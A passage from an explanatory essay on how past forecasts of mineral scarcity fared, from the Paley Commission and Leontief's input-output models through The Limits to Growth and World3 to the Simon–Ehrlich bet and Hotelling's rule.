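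Another possibility was that Americans were importing their minerals inside finished goods. A country that buys foreign steel needs less pig iron of its own, and US imports of manufactured goods had grown enormously. However, exports had grown by about the same dollar amount, and Cooper's rough calculation suggested that they contained about as much mineral material as the imports. He did not consider this conclusive, because his data covered American production methods and did not show which materials were in specific imports.

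Cooper concluded, mostly by elimination, that technical change was the main cause, but he did not measure how much metal particular inventions had saved. In *Iron & Steel*, an early review of the report, John Sullivan (1959) noted that the commission considered technological changes as well as statistical trends. Cooper objected that it allowed only for changes already known in 1950, while manufacturers kept finding ways to make the same product with less material or with a cheaper one. Technical change is still the most plausible explanation, because it accounts for the fall in material use per dollar even where prices had not risen much.

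Cooper rejected the defence that the commission's forecast of shortage failed because people heeded it. The commission mostly recommended finding and developing new supplies, especially abroad, and the government adopted several of its recommendations. It did little to encourage conservation and made no concrete proposals for developing substitutes. Its advice may have increased supply, but it can hardly explain why demand was lower than projected. Cooper allowed that firms may have economised because they feared scarcity, but they were not carrying out the commission's programme.

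### Leontief's projections for 2000

The commission's method depended on a direct link between each mineral and a few broad totals. Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, had developed a way to trace demand through every industry on the way to the final buyer. An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry, and dividing these purchases by the buyer's output gives coefficients. Suppose that each dollar of cars takes 20 cents of steel, and each dollar of steel takes another 10 cents of steel to produce. If households buy $900 million of cars, steel output *s* must satisfy

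*s* = 0.2 × 900 + 0.1*s*,

so *s* is $200 million. If each million dollars of steel needs 5 tonnes of manganese, the cars require 1,000 tonnes, although no carmaker bought any manganese. For a whole economy, let *x* be the list of industry outputs, *A* the table of coefficients and *y* the purchases of final buyers. Then *x* = *Ax* + *y*, which gives

*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying each industry's output by its mineral use per dollar gives the total demand for each mineral.

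Leontief, Koo and colleagues applied this method to 26 minerals in *The Future of Nonfuel Minerals in the U.S. and World Economy*, using a world model with 15 regions linked by trade. Among other questions, they examined what would happen if the United States recycled more or tried to become self-sufficient. The arithmetic is exact, but a projection for 2000 needs the coefficients of 2000, which the team estimated by surveying studies of material use, extending past trends and then consulting experts.

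Emilio Fontela (2000), in *Leontief and the Future of the World Economy*, criticized all the world models of the early 1970s for leaving out the process by which scarcity raises prices and higher prices lead to new technology. In the version of Leontief's model built for the United Nations, even a large rise in a metal's price did not reduce manufacturers' use of it unless the economists running the model lowered the input coefficient themselves.

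In *Long-Term Projections of Non-Fuel Minerals* (2005), Ira Sohn, who had worked on the minerals projections, compared the 1981 figures with world consumption in 2000 for eight minerals: aluminium, copper, iron, mercury, nickel, phosphate rock, potash and tin. The differences were all positive, ranging from +43% for nickel to +229% for potash.

A positive difference here means that the projection was too high, as in Cooper's table. If it meant that the projection was too low, projected potash use in 2000 would be well below actual world use in 1970. The tin figures also support this reading, since the team projected world use of 727,000 tonnes in 2000, when the world's mines produced less than 300,000 tonnes.

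Sohn traces the differences to economic growth, technology, government policy and, for the metals, recycling rates. Recycling does not explain the difference for potash, the worst case, because farmers spread it on fields. Policy and politics probably mattered more there, since fertiliser use collapsed in the former Soviet Union after 1990. Regulation mattered most for mercury, which governments restricted because it is poisonous.

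Fontela's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the error slower economic growth could explain. In the main scenario of the UN version of the model, output grew by 4.0% a year in developed countries and 7.2% in developing countries between 1970 and 2000. The actual rates were about 2.5% and 4.1%. Over 30 years, these differences would make projected output about 55% too high in developed countries and about 140% too high in developing ones. If mineral use rose in proportion to output, this could account for all of the 43% error for nickel but not the 229% error for potash.

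The minerals study, however, had its own growth assumptions. For the United States, it used a Bureau of Labor Statistics rate of 3.1% a year from 1972 to 2000, and the economy grew at about that rate. Its projection of 3.5 million tonnes for US zinc use in 2000 was still more than twice the actual figure, so slow growth cannot explain the error. The projection assumed too much metal per dollar of output, as the Paley Commission's had.

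### The Bureau of Mines checks its own forecasts

The US Bureau of Mines, then the government's main source of mineral statistics, had been forecasting mineral consumption since 1970. For each use of a mineral, its staff picked likely explanatory variables from a list of 75, such as national output, population and the output of particular industries. They kept the variable that had best matched past consumption and used an outside forecast of it to project future consumption. A specialist in the commodity then adjusted the result and gave low, high and most probable figures.

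Choosing a variable by its past fit is risky, because many economic series rise together for 15 or 20 years and then diverge. Landsberg had already warned, in a list of obstacles to useful projections (Resources for the Future, 1975), against relying on past relationships that were convenient for calculation but whose logic nobody understood.

In *Mineral Consumption Forecasting*, the Bureau's economist John Bennett tested the forecasts in 1986, long before their target year of 2000. He applied each forecast's growth rate to actual consumption in the base year to calculate how much of the mineral the country or the world would have used in 1980–83 if the forecast had been right. He then divided this amount by actual consumption in those years. Starting from the same statistics was important because forecasters often disagreed about past consumption. One had used a figure for US chromium consumption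 in the early 1970s that was a third lower than the figure in later data.

For nine metals, the Bureau's forecasts implied US consumption 1.23 to 1.69 times the actual amount. Its world forecasts were closer, at 1.08 to 1.46 times the actual amount, but all were too high. The forecasts started from 1978, so the US errors of 23% to 69% had appeared within five years. By comparison, half of the Paley projections were within 20% after more than two decades.

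Bennett cautioned that 1980–83 was a low point in the business cycle. The Bureau had assumed that the US economy would grow by 3.0% a year, but it shrank in both 1980 and 1982. Even so, output in 1983 was less than 10% below the assumed path, too small a gap to explain the errors unless metal use fell much further than output. To some extent it did, because people put off buying cars and machinery in a recession. The test therefore shows that the Bureau's forecasts were unreliable over a few years, but it is weak evidence about their accuracy over twenty.

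Bennett applied the same test to four outside forecasts, including Leontief's, and almost all of their ratios were also above 1. Wilfred Malenbaum of the University of Pennsylvania came closest for several metals. He assumed that countries use more metal per dollar of output while they industrialise and less as they grow rich and spend more on services. His forecasts of world use of aluminium, chromium, copper, nickel and tungsten were within 10% of the actual totals. But he too had expected faster economic growth than occurred, and Bennett pointed out that forecasts this close might have been too low if they had used the correct growth rate.

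### What the errors meant for decisions

Many of the Paley Commission's errors did little harm. Landsberg argues that its huge overestimate of magnesium demand had no consequences, because there was plenty of magnesium for both the projected and the actual demand. The commission wanted to know whether supplies would be adequate, and for most materials an order-of-magnitude estimate was enough to answer that. Evan Just (1959), in *Copper, Lead, And Zinc*, noted that the commission had not claimed pinpoint accuracy in its report.

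The commission's main advice was to buy materials wherever they were cheapest, with due regard for security, and it rejected self-sufficiency as a "self-imposed blockade". This advice did not depend on the figures either, since it was sensible whether copper use grew by 31% or 43%. According to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Report of the President's Materials Policy* (1952), Truman sent the report to Congress without asking for specific measures and told the National Security Resources Board to keep the materials situation under review. The government abolished the board before the permanent system the commission wanted was in place.

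Tom Mohide, a former mining official in Ontario, wrote in The Northern Miner's *Famous forecasts* that the commission's report and the Korean War helped bring about large American stockpiling contracts for nickel and other metals, which benefited Canadian mines. The report cannot have been the only reason, because a 1950 law had already created incentives to expand mineral supply, according to testimony to the U.S. Congress in the early 1970s. The commission overestimated nickel use by 26%, but the metal's real price more than doubled by 1972, so buying it early was not necessarily a mistake.

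The commission thought US reserves of natural gas were short and expected gas use to decline before the end of the century. It therefore wanted to keep gas for homes and shops and opposed building pipelines to supply factory boilers. Gas use instead almost quadrupled between 1950 and 1972. If the government had enforced the commission's preference, factories would have burned more coal or oil to save a fuel that was much more plentiful than the commission believed. But the commission wanted prices, not regulation, to direct gas to its best uses, which would let factories keep using gas if the forecast was wrong.

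The Bureau of Mines forecasts had a more direct official use, which was to help the Secretary of the Interior carry out his duties under the law on strategic stockpiles. The Bureau also intended them for planning investment in American mines. Its forecast for US nickel use in 1980–83 was about 50% too high. A reserve meant to cover three years of use at the forecast rate would have lasted about four and a half years at the actual rate, so the government would have spent too much but been well prepared for a war. A company that opened a mine because of the same forecast could have gone bankrupt.

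The last obstacle on Landsberg's list was the failure to tell readers what a projection was for. This was hard to avoid because the purpose kept changing. Leonard Fischman (1975), in *Materials Policy Our Changing Goals*, described how American concern had moved from self-sufficiency to secure supplies, then to whether there would be enough for everyone, and by 1970 to worldwide limits to growth. After the 1973 oil embargo, it returned to security. Planning for an embargo requires knowing who controls the supply, while assessing ultimate limits requires looking much further ahead than 25 years.

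## The Limits to Growth and its reserve tables

Around 1970, concern about minerals widened from American supplies to global limits. The most famous result was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, which sold millions of copies in 30 languages. The Club of Rome, a private group of scientists, officials and business people, had asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study how population, industry, food, pollution and resource use affect one another.

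*The Limits to Growth* deals with minerals in two separate ways. A table gives the number of years that known reserves of 19 minerals and fuels would last. A computer model called World3, which simulates the world economy from 1900 to 2100, represents them all as a single imaginary resource. Critics have often quoted dates from the table as though they were the model's forecast.

### Years left when use keeps growing

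The reserves in the table come from the US Bureau of Mines. The book calls the years-left ratio the static reserve index. The authors thought it misleading because use of every mineral was growing, so they added an exponential reserve index. Suppose that use starts at *U* tonnes a year and grows continuously at a rate *r*. After *t* years, total use is

*U*(eʳᵗ − 1) ÷ *r*.

A reserve that would last *s* years at constant use contains *sU* tonnes. Setting the two amounts equal gives

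*t* = ln(1 + *rs*) ÷ *r*.

This is almost the same as the formula for zinc in the first section, except that growth is continuous instead of yearly.

For tin, the book gives 17 years at constant use and a growth rate of 1.1%, so

*t* = ln(1 + 0.011 × 17) ÷ 0.011 ≈ 15.6 years.

The book's figure is 15 years. With five times the reserves, *s* becomes 85 and the formula gives 60 years, compared with 61 in the book. Tin use was growing so slowly that five times the reserves would last about four times as long.

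Aluminium is a better example of the argument in *The Limits to Growth*. Its reserves would have lasted 100 years at constant use, but only 31 years if use grew by 6.4% a year. Five times the reserves would have lasted 500 years at constant use, but only 55 years with that growth. If use grows at an annual rate *r*, multiplying a reserve by five adds at most ln 5 ÷ *r* years, which is 25 years at 6.4% growth and 146 years at 1.1%. Jevons had found the same effect for coal. Both calculations depend on fast growth continuing for decades.

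### Four entries half a century later

The next table compares four of the book's entries, converted to modern units, with recent figures. The recent figures for metals are U.S. Geological Survey estimates for 2024.

| Mineral | Reserves in the book | Years left if use grew | Years left with five times the reserves | Recent reserves | Recent annual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11,000 tonnes | 9 | 29 | about 64,000 tonnes | 3,300 tonnes |
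| Tin | 4.4 million tonnes | 15 | 61 | about 4.2 million tonnes | 300,000 tonnes |
| Mercury | 115,000 tonnes | 13 | 41 | no world estimate | roughly 1,200 tonnes |
| Petroleum | 455 billion barrels | 20 | 50 | about 1,700 billion barrels | about 39 billion barrels |

If the table's lifetimes are counted from 1970, gold would have run out in 1979, mercury in 1983, tin in 1985 and oil in 1990. The printed figure of 13 years for mercury seems to be an error, since the formula gives 11. With five times the reserves, gold would have lasted until 1999, mercury until 2011, oil until 2020 and tin until 2031, the only one of these dates still to come.

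For gold, the main error was to treat reserves as fixed. Mines have produced roughly 120,000 tonnes since 1970, about eleven times the reserve listed in the book. Gold cost about $36 an ounce in 1970, and the later rise in price made ore of much lower grade worth mining. For mercury, the assumed growth rate was wrong. At 2.6% a year, annual use would have reached about 36,000 tonnes by 2024, but restrictions on the metal removed most of its buyers.

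Both errors affected tin and oil. Tin reserves are about the same size as in 1970, although mines have since extracted roughly three times that amount. Tin output is about a third lower than it would be if it had grown by 1.1% a year. Producers have extracted about three times the 1970 oil reserve, but oil output grew by less than 2% a year instead of 3.9%, so the world has not yet used five times that reserve. According to the book, copper had 21 years left, but copper reserves are much larger now than they were then.

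### World3 and the standard run

World3 tracks five quantities: population, industrial capital, food, pollution and the remaining stock of non-renewable resources. Feedback loops connect them. In positive loops, growth leads to more growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, part of which is invested in new factories. Negative loops slow growth, since more people die in a larger population and more machines wear out in a larger stock. The loops also affect each other. For instance, hunger and pollution raise the death rate, and farms need fertiliser and tractors from industry.

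The team assumed that in 1970 the world had enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. It also assumed that as incomes rose, use per person would follow the American pattern, climbing steeply and then levelling off. The average American at the time used about seven times the world average.

Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, describes how depletion affects the rest of the economy in the model. Extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half of the original resource is gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter is left. That leaves 40% of industrial capital for everything else, down from 95%.

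In the standard run, which assumes no major change in how people behave, growth ends because so much capital goes into mining that industry can no longer replace its worn-out equipment. Industrial output falls, and so do farming and health care, which depend on it. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, and then hunger and poor health care raise the death rate.

By the reserve table's formula, a supply that would last 250 years at constant use lasts about 60 years, until around 2030, if use grows by 4% a year. A supply twice as large lasts about 76 years.

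When the team doubled the resources in World3, growth still ended, but pollution was now the main cause. They then added recycling that cut the need for newly mined material to a quarter, and pollution stopped growth again. After they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, food ran short. Higher crop yields and perfect birth control postponed the crisis without preventing it. The runs that avoided collapse also had deliberate limits on population and industrial growth.

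The economy overshoots its limits in these runs because of delays. Pollution may take decades to harm people, and a young population keeps growing long after couples start having fewer children. By the time the damage is obvious, the economy has grown well past the level it can sustain.

### What the authors claimed

*The Limits to Growth* included its reserve table to illustrate how growth in use shortens the life of a stock. It said that actual availability would depend on "factors much more complicated" than either the constant-use index or the exponential-growth index could express, and gave chromium as an example. Chromium reserves would have lasted 420 years at constant use and 95 years if use kept growing at the rate of the time. A separate model that included prices, better mining technology and substitution gave 125 years, or 145 if the reserves were doubled.

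Meadows and her colleagues also denied that World3 made predictions, and they claimed that each run was valid only up to the point where growth ends. In every run, the economy was still growing in 2000. Turner places the collapse in the standard run around the middle of this century.

The claim that the book forecast collapse by 2000 is therefore false, but it has persisted. Turner traces it partly to a 1972 New York Times review, in which three economists said the book predicted that vital materials would run out within 40 years. In 2002 the United Nations Environment Programme repeated the claim about 2000 in its *Global Environment Outlook*. Turner also objects that critics quote how long known reserves would last and ignore the figures for reserves five times as large. The complaint about selective quotation is fair, but it is a weak defence of the index, because most of the later dates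 based on those larger reserves have also passed for the four minerals above.

*The Limits to Growth* did not always keep to its own caution. It called the exponential index the "probable lifetime" of a resource if growth continued. It also said that, without major change, population and industrial growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", a conditional forecast with a deadline in the 2070s. Another forecast was that most important minerals would be extremely costly in 100 years if demand kept growing exponentially. It is too early to judge either forecast.

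### Prices and technology

In "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973), the economist William Nordhaus objected that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester had not tested the relationships in his prototype of World3 against data. Nordhaus also found no continuing technical progress in the model and, like Fontela later, no response to prices. When he used more favourable assumptions about technology and population, the model no longer produced a collapse.

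Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had compared the model's relationships with data one at a time, although several act together in the model. The *Limits* team answered the objection about prices by saying that a price is only a signal of scarcity. World3 leaves out prices and moves capital into mining directly. This is a reasonable way to represent how suppliers respond, but it omits buyers, who may redesign a product or switch materials when a metal becomes expensive. The chromium model included substitution, but World3 has no comparable response to a high price.

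The Limits to Growth did include runs with recycling, pollution control and better crops, but these were mostly one-off improvements in a world where growth continued. If resource use grows by 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at constant use lasts only 60. Cutting resource needs per dollar of output to a quarter, once, extends that to 93 years. Cooper's figures for the United States imply a steadier improvement, with copper use per dollar of output falling by about 2.4% a year between 1950 and 1972. If the world achieved that rate for all resources while output grew by 4% a year, resource use would grow by 1.6% a year and the supply would last about 100 years. If needs per dollar fell as fast as output grew, it would last the full 250.

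Much of the dispute is therefore about how long and how quickly efficiency can keep improving. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) cites several studies that found World3 sensitive to its parameters and starting values. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports supporters' reply that most runs end in collapse under varying assumptions. Both claims can be true, because larger stocks and one-off savings mostly change the date or cause of the collapse, whereas continuing improvement can keep it from happening within the model's period.

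In 1992 the team revised its model so that new technologies appeared in response to problems such as pollution, instead of on a date the modellers had chosen. Nordhaus returned to the subject that year and estimated that limited land and resources would slow economic growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, a noticeable slowdown but not a collapse.

Gaya Herrington, a sustainability researcher, defended *The Limits to Growth* more recently in her Harvard thesis, Branderhorst (2020), *Update to Limits to Growth*, written under an earlier name. The economist Robert Solow had argued in 1973 that price pressures would increase public support for taxes on scarce resources. Herrington replies that this has not happened, and that fossil fuel subsidies amount to 6.5% of world output. Most of that figure is damage from pollution and other costs that fuel users do not pay. It is good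 evidence that markets may fail to limit pollution, but it is hardly relevant to metals, whose buyers do pay more when supplies are short.

### Comparing World3 with the data

Turner compared the original projections with data for 1970 to 2000. He used eight variables: population, birth rate, death rate, food, services and industrial output per person, the fraction of resources remaining, and pollution. Services and pollution required proxies: electricity use and literacy for services, and the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1900 for pollution. He set most of the data equal to the model's values in 1970, so he was mainly testing how each variable changed afterwards.

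To measure fit, he took the difference between model and data every five years and calculated

√(average of squared differences) ÷ average of the data.

A result of 20% means the typical gap is a fifth of the average observed value. The standard run scored below 20% on everything except the death rate, and overall it fitted much better than the runs with advanced technology or a stabilised world. The close match for population was partly luck, because errors in the birth and death rates cancelled out.

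The resource test was much weaker. Turner treated metals as unlimited and counted only energy. Estimates of the original energy stock varied so widely that between 76% and 91% of it could have remained in 2000, a range that covered most of what the three runs projected. The standard run projected slightly less than 76%. Randers, who co-wrote the book, acknowledged in 2000 that fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and he came to expect pollution to end growth instead.

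Turner argued that a serious flaw in one part of such an interconnected model would have spread to the others and spoiled its fit with the data. But the parts that cause the collapse were barely active before 2000. Depletion has little effect on the modelled economy until nearly half of the resource is gone. Pollution had roughly tripled since 1970, but in World3 it shortens life expectancy by 10% only when it reaches 40 times the 1970 level. A model with no limits could have matched the same thirty years. Turner accepted that only the collapse itself, or independent evidence that the thresholds are accurate, could confirm the forecast.

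Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, published a test based on her thesis, using data available in 2019. She added human welfare and the ecological footprint, a measure of human demand on nature, and compared ten variables with four runs of the 2004 version of World3. The thesis counts how often each run was among the closest, with ties counted for every run involved:

| Run | Variables on which it fitted best |
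|---|---|
| Standard run | 4 |
| Standard run with twice the resources | 6 |
| Advanced technology | 7 |
| Stabilised world | 3 |

Two variables did not fit any of the runs well enough to count. The change from Turner (2014) is substantial, since the standard run was the closest on six variables in that update. This change does not show which future is more likely, because the run with twice the resources and the technology run hardly differ before 2020, though the first ends in a steep decline and the second in a moderate one.

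In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington wrote that she knew of no other model that had forecast so accurately for several decades. But she tested a version recalibrated with data up to about 1990, which fitted better than the 1972 original. She also added 21 metals together and assumed that they could all replace one another. If she added them by weight, as her thesis suggests, the total is mostly iron and would not reveal a shortage of tin or silver.

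Her measure of the rate of change reveals more than the overall fit. She subtracts the actual change over the last five years from the modelled change and divides by the actual change, so a result below −100% means that model and data moved in opposite directions. For the standard run, it was −230% for food per person, −109% for the death rate and −123% for one measure of industrial output per person. In the model, food and industrial output per person had begun to fall and the death rate to rise, while the data still showed the opposite. Five years of data are not enough to reject the model, and the food series ended in 2013. But these are early signs against the standard run's timing, although the levels still matched well.

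Resilience reports that Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3 in 2023 to match the record of world development more closely. Their version still shows a collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. Because they chose its parameters to fit the past, the good fit is not independent evidence for the downturn.

Measuring the share of the world's industrial capital used to extract fuels and minerals would test the resource mechanism more directly. In the standard run, that share must rise far above 5% before depletion can make industrial output fall.

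## The Simon–Ehrlich bet and the long record of metal prices

World3 did not include prices, which Tilton and many other economists prefer as a measure of scarcity. In 1980 the American economist Julian Simon offered to bet that the real price of a raw material would not rise by a future date. Anyone who expected shortages could choose the material and any date more than a year away. Paul Ehrlich, whose forecast of mass famine in the 1970s had already failed, accepted with two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte. They wanted to do so "before other greedy people jump in", a phrase that Dunn (1997), in *ECON*, quotes from Wired magazine.

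### The terms and the result

Ehrlich's group chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980, and both sides agreed to value the same quantities ten years later. Simon would pay the group any gain in the basket's inflation-adjusted value, and the group would pay him any loss. Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000 in 1980 money, but Simon's possible loss had no limit.

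All five real prices fell. The table uses the changes given by Econlib and applies them to the original $200.

| Metal | Change in real price, 1980–90 | Value of the $200 in 1990, in 1980 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | −18% | $164 |
| Chromium | −40% | $120 |
| Nickel | −3% | $194 |
| Tin | −72% | $56 |
| Tungsten | −57% | $86 |
| Whole basket | −38% | $620 |

In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, which is more than the loss in the table because it was in 1990 dollars. US consumer prices had risen by 58% since 1980, so the cheque was worth about $365 in 1980 money. That agrees with the 36% real fall reported in Human Progress' *Luck or insight?*, and the small difference from 38% probably comes from different price data. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) treats the $576 as the basket's real loss, which would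 mean a fall of 58%. In nominal terms, the basket was worth almost exactly $1,000 in both 1980 and 1990. Copper and nickel had risen, while the other three metals had fallen.

### Why the five prices fell

Tin and tungsten account for about two-thirds of the loss. Tin had become very expensive in the late 1970s, so manufacturers switched to aluminium and plastic packaging, and miners opened rich deposits in the Brazilian Amazon. An international agreement kept the price up for a while by holding tin off the market. Its managers ran out of money in October 1985, and by March 1986 the price had fallen from $5.50 to $2.50 a pound. Producers then tried to form a new cartel, but Brazil and China stayed outside it. The two mined around 40% of the world's tin, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut*.

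China was also the main reason tungsten's price fell. According to USGS's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013), recession cut demand in the early 1980s while China increased its exports. The price of concentrate fell from at least $120 per short ton unit (20 pounds of tungsten oxide) to $28 in late 1986. It recovered to $64 in 1988, then halved by late 1990, even though Western factories were using plenty of tungsten.

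The price of chromium metal more than tripled between 1972 and 1980. Jet engines need alloys that contain chromium, and airlines were ordering many aircraft. Aircraft orders collapsed in 1982, which probably helps explain why the metal's price fell about 40% by 1983. Most chromium goes into stainless steel as ferrochromium, an alloy with iron. A steel boom raised the price of ferrochromium to a peak in 1989, but producers had built too much capacity, and the price fell by more than a third in a year.

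Nickel's price followed the same steel boom and ended the decade almost where it had started. Copper stocks piled up in the recession of 1982–84, and American mines cut costs and closed capacity. Demand later recovered, and copper reached $1.68 a pound in December 1988, well above its 1980 price even after adjusting for inflation. Our World in Data points out that if the bet had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would both have been more expensive than in 1980.

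### What the two sides thought prices measured

Simon argued that a shortage raises the price, and that people respond by using less, looking for new deposits, inventing substitutes and recycling. He expected these responses to leave the price lower than before the shortage. He also argued that a larger population would contain more people to find solutions. Of the five metals, tin fits his argument best, since high prices brought both new mines and substitutes. Tungsten fits less well, because the additional supply came from a Chinese state industry that did not respond to prices as Simon described.

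Ehrlich did not change his mind. Meadows (1991) quotes him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is well as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive, but he called that a minor point. He was more worried about the planet's declining ability to absorb the damage people do to it.

Donella Meadows, who had co-written *The Limits to Growth*, raised the familiar objections that prices give little warning of depletion and omit environmental costs. She argued that Ehrlich should have bet on ore grades or on the capital needed to produce a tonne of metal.

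Ore grades are a poor measure of scarcity, because better technology lets companies mine lower-grade ore at a profit. The capital needed per tonne is a better measure, much as depletion in World3 raises the capital needed to obtain resources. Still, Ehrlich had accepted price as the measure and chosen the metals and the period himself.

Simon offered a second bet of up to $20,000, but Ehrlich declined. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a bet on a set of mainly environmental indicators, and Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, reports that a later evaluation found mixed results on the Ehrlich–Schneider indicators and large improvements on Simon's.

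### Running the bet over other years

The decade of the bet might have favored Simon by chance. In *Luck or skill?* (2010), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski tested this with prices from 1900 to 2008. For every possible starting year, they took a basket containing equal values of the five metals and calculated its real value 10 and 25 years later. In *Luck or insight?*, Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy repeated the 10-year test with data to 2019, but measured prices in hours of work instead of adjusting them for inflation.

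| Test | Simon wins | Ehrlich wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, 10 years | 38.4% | 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 25 years | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| Human Progress, 10 years, in hours of work | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| Human Progress, the same without war years | 69.9% | 30.1% |

Kiel and colleagues concluded that Simon had been lucky, since his bet covered one of the 15 worst of 99 decades for metal prices. But these decades overlap heavily. The decade from 1997 to 2007 shares nine years with the one from 1998 to 2008, so the record contains only about ten separate decades. If each side had an even chance in every decade, one side or the other would win at least six out of ten about three-quarters of the time. A split of 62 to 38 is therefore weak evidence that Ehrlich had the better side of the bet.

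The form of the bet also favoured Ehrlich. Suppose someone puts $200 into each of two metals, and one doubles in price while the other halves. The $400 basket is now worth $500, a gain of 25%, although the typical metal has become no more expensive. Baskets of equal dollar amounts tend to gain whenever prices move apart. This may be why Ehrlich wins most of the baskets, while Our World in Data found that each side would have won about half the time when it tested each metal separately over successive decades.

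In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Emmett and Grabowski examined what each man could have known in 1980. They treated Simon as a trader who had sold the metals short, so he profited if their prices fell. They found that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose his metals and amounts carefully.

Pooley and Tupy's result without war years deserves less weight. The contract's war clause cancelled the bet only if the United States was at war in September 1990, but they removed the years of five wars, including the War on Terror. Wars often push metal prices up, so this excludes many of the periods Ehrlich would have won. Their other change, from real prices to hours of work, matters even more.

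### The same metals in 2025

The choice of 1980 as the starting year greatly helped Simon. In 1980 dollars, the quantities of metal in the bet would have cost about $640 in the mid-to-late 1950s, $1,000 in 1980, about $635 in 1990 and roughly $510 in 2005. The fall that won Simon the bet reversed a rise that had taken about 25 years. By August 2011, after a decade of rapid growth in China, the metals were again worth more than in 1980, according to The Economist's *A famous bet recalculated* (2011).

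The next table extends the bet to 2025, using approximate average prices for that year and the US consumer price index. The index rose from 82.4 in 1980 to about 322 in 2025, so dividing a 2025 price by 3.91 converts it into 1980 dollars. A metric ton unit of tungsten is 10 kilograms of tungsten oxide.

| Metal | Price in 1980 | Price in 2025 | 2025 price in 1980 dollars | Value of the original $200 |
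|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper (pound) | $1.01 | $4.50 | $1.15 | $228 |
| Chromium metal (pound) | $3.48 | $5.00 | $1.28 | $73 |
| Nickel (pound) | $2.96 | $6.90 | $1.76 | $119 |
| Tin (pound) | $8.46 | $15.40 | $3.94 | $93 |
| Tungsten (metric ton unit) | $143 | $500 | $128 | $178 |
| Whole basket | | | | $691 |

Simon would still win, with real prices down about 31%, and Ehrlich would owe him about $1,200 in 2025 dollars. The chromium price is the least certain because no exchange trades the metal, but doubling it would add only $73.

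The size of the fall depends on the measure of inflation. The price index for personal consumption expenditures, which many economists prefer, rose about 3.06-fold, so by that measure the basket's real price fell by about 12%. Average hourly pay rose about 4.6-fold, so the hours of work needed to buy the basket fell by about 41%.

The date matters even more. With the other four metals at their 2025 prices, Ehrlich would win if tungsten cost more than about $1,400 a unit. Tungsten passed that price in early 2026, largely because of Chinese export controls. One metal could therefore reverse the result of a 45-year bet for a reason unrelated to depletion.

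### Hotelling's rule

Both sides took a rising price as a sign of growing scarcity. But in 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling had shown that the price of a finite resource could rise even in a market that worked perfectly, because ore in the ground is an investment that its owner can sell now or hold for later.

Suppose a tonne of copper sells for $7,000 and costs $5,000 to extract. The unmined tonne is worth the difference, $2,000. An owner who mines it today and invests the $2,000 at 5% interest will have $2,100 in a year. Leaving it in the ground is equally attractive only if it will be worth $2,100 by then. If owners expect it to be worth less, they mine more now, and today's price falls until waiting is as profitable as selling. If they expect it to be worth more, they hold ore back and today's price rises.

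Hotelling's rule is that the value of an unmined tonne should rise at the rate of interest. If *P*ₜ is the metal's price after *t* years, *c*ₜ the extraction cost and *r* the interest rate, then

*P*ₜ = *c*ₜ + (*P*₀ − *c*₀)(1 + *r*)ᵗ.

The price of the metal need not rise at that rate, because it also includes the cost of extraction. If the cost stays at $5,000, the price rises to $7,100 in the first year, an increase of only 1.4%. If better technology cuts the cost by 3% a year, the price falls at first:

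| Year | Extraction cost | Value in the ground | Price of the metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| 5 | $4,294 | $2,553 | $6,846 |
| 10 | $3,687 | $3,258 | $6,945 |
| 20 | $2,719 | $5,307 | $8,026 |
| 30 | $2,005 | $8,644 | $10,649 |

Simon would win a ten-year bet on this metal, and Ehrlich would win a twenty-year one, although the process is the same throughout. Ehrlich's image of the falling man has some basis in theory, because a price can decline for years while the stock shrinks and its value rises.

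Real markets depart from the rule in several ways. In Hotelling's simplest model, the stock is known and uniform in quality, but companies keep finding deposits, and each large discovery lowers the value of the ore that others own. A company will also not pay much more for a tonne in the ground than it would cost to find another. Where ore is plentiful, its value in the ground may be a very small part of the metal's price, so even a steep rise in that value would barely affect the price. Mines are built for a certain output and cannot easily change it when interest rates change. Governments that need money may sell regardless.

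The rule is also hard to test, because statistics record the price of metal and seldom the value of unmined ore. Flat or falling metal prices do not disprove it, but they suggest that the rising value of unmined ore has not yet outweighed falling costs and new discoveries.

### Prices since the nineteenth century

Simon took much of his optimism from *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), in which Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse measured the labour and capital needed to produce a unit of raw material in the United States from 1870 to 1957. For minerals, the amount needed fell by more than three-quarters, whereas it should have risen if companies had been forced onto much worse deposits. Timber was the main exception to the decline among raw materials. The result is strong evidence that technology had outpaced depletion up to 1957, but it does not show how long that could continue.

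Margaret Slade asked in 1982 whether the trend was turning. She fitted a curve to the real prices of eleven metals and fuels from about 1870 to 1978:

*P* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*².

If *b* is negative and *c* positive, the price falls until year −*b*/(2*c*) and rises afterwards. Slade found this U shape for all eleven. She attributed this to new technology lowering costs at first, with gains that eventually become too small to offset poorer ore, much as in the last table.

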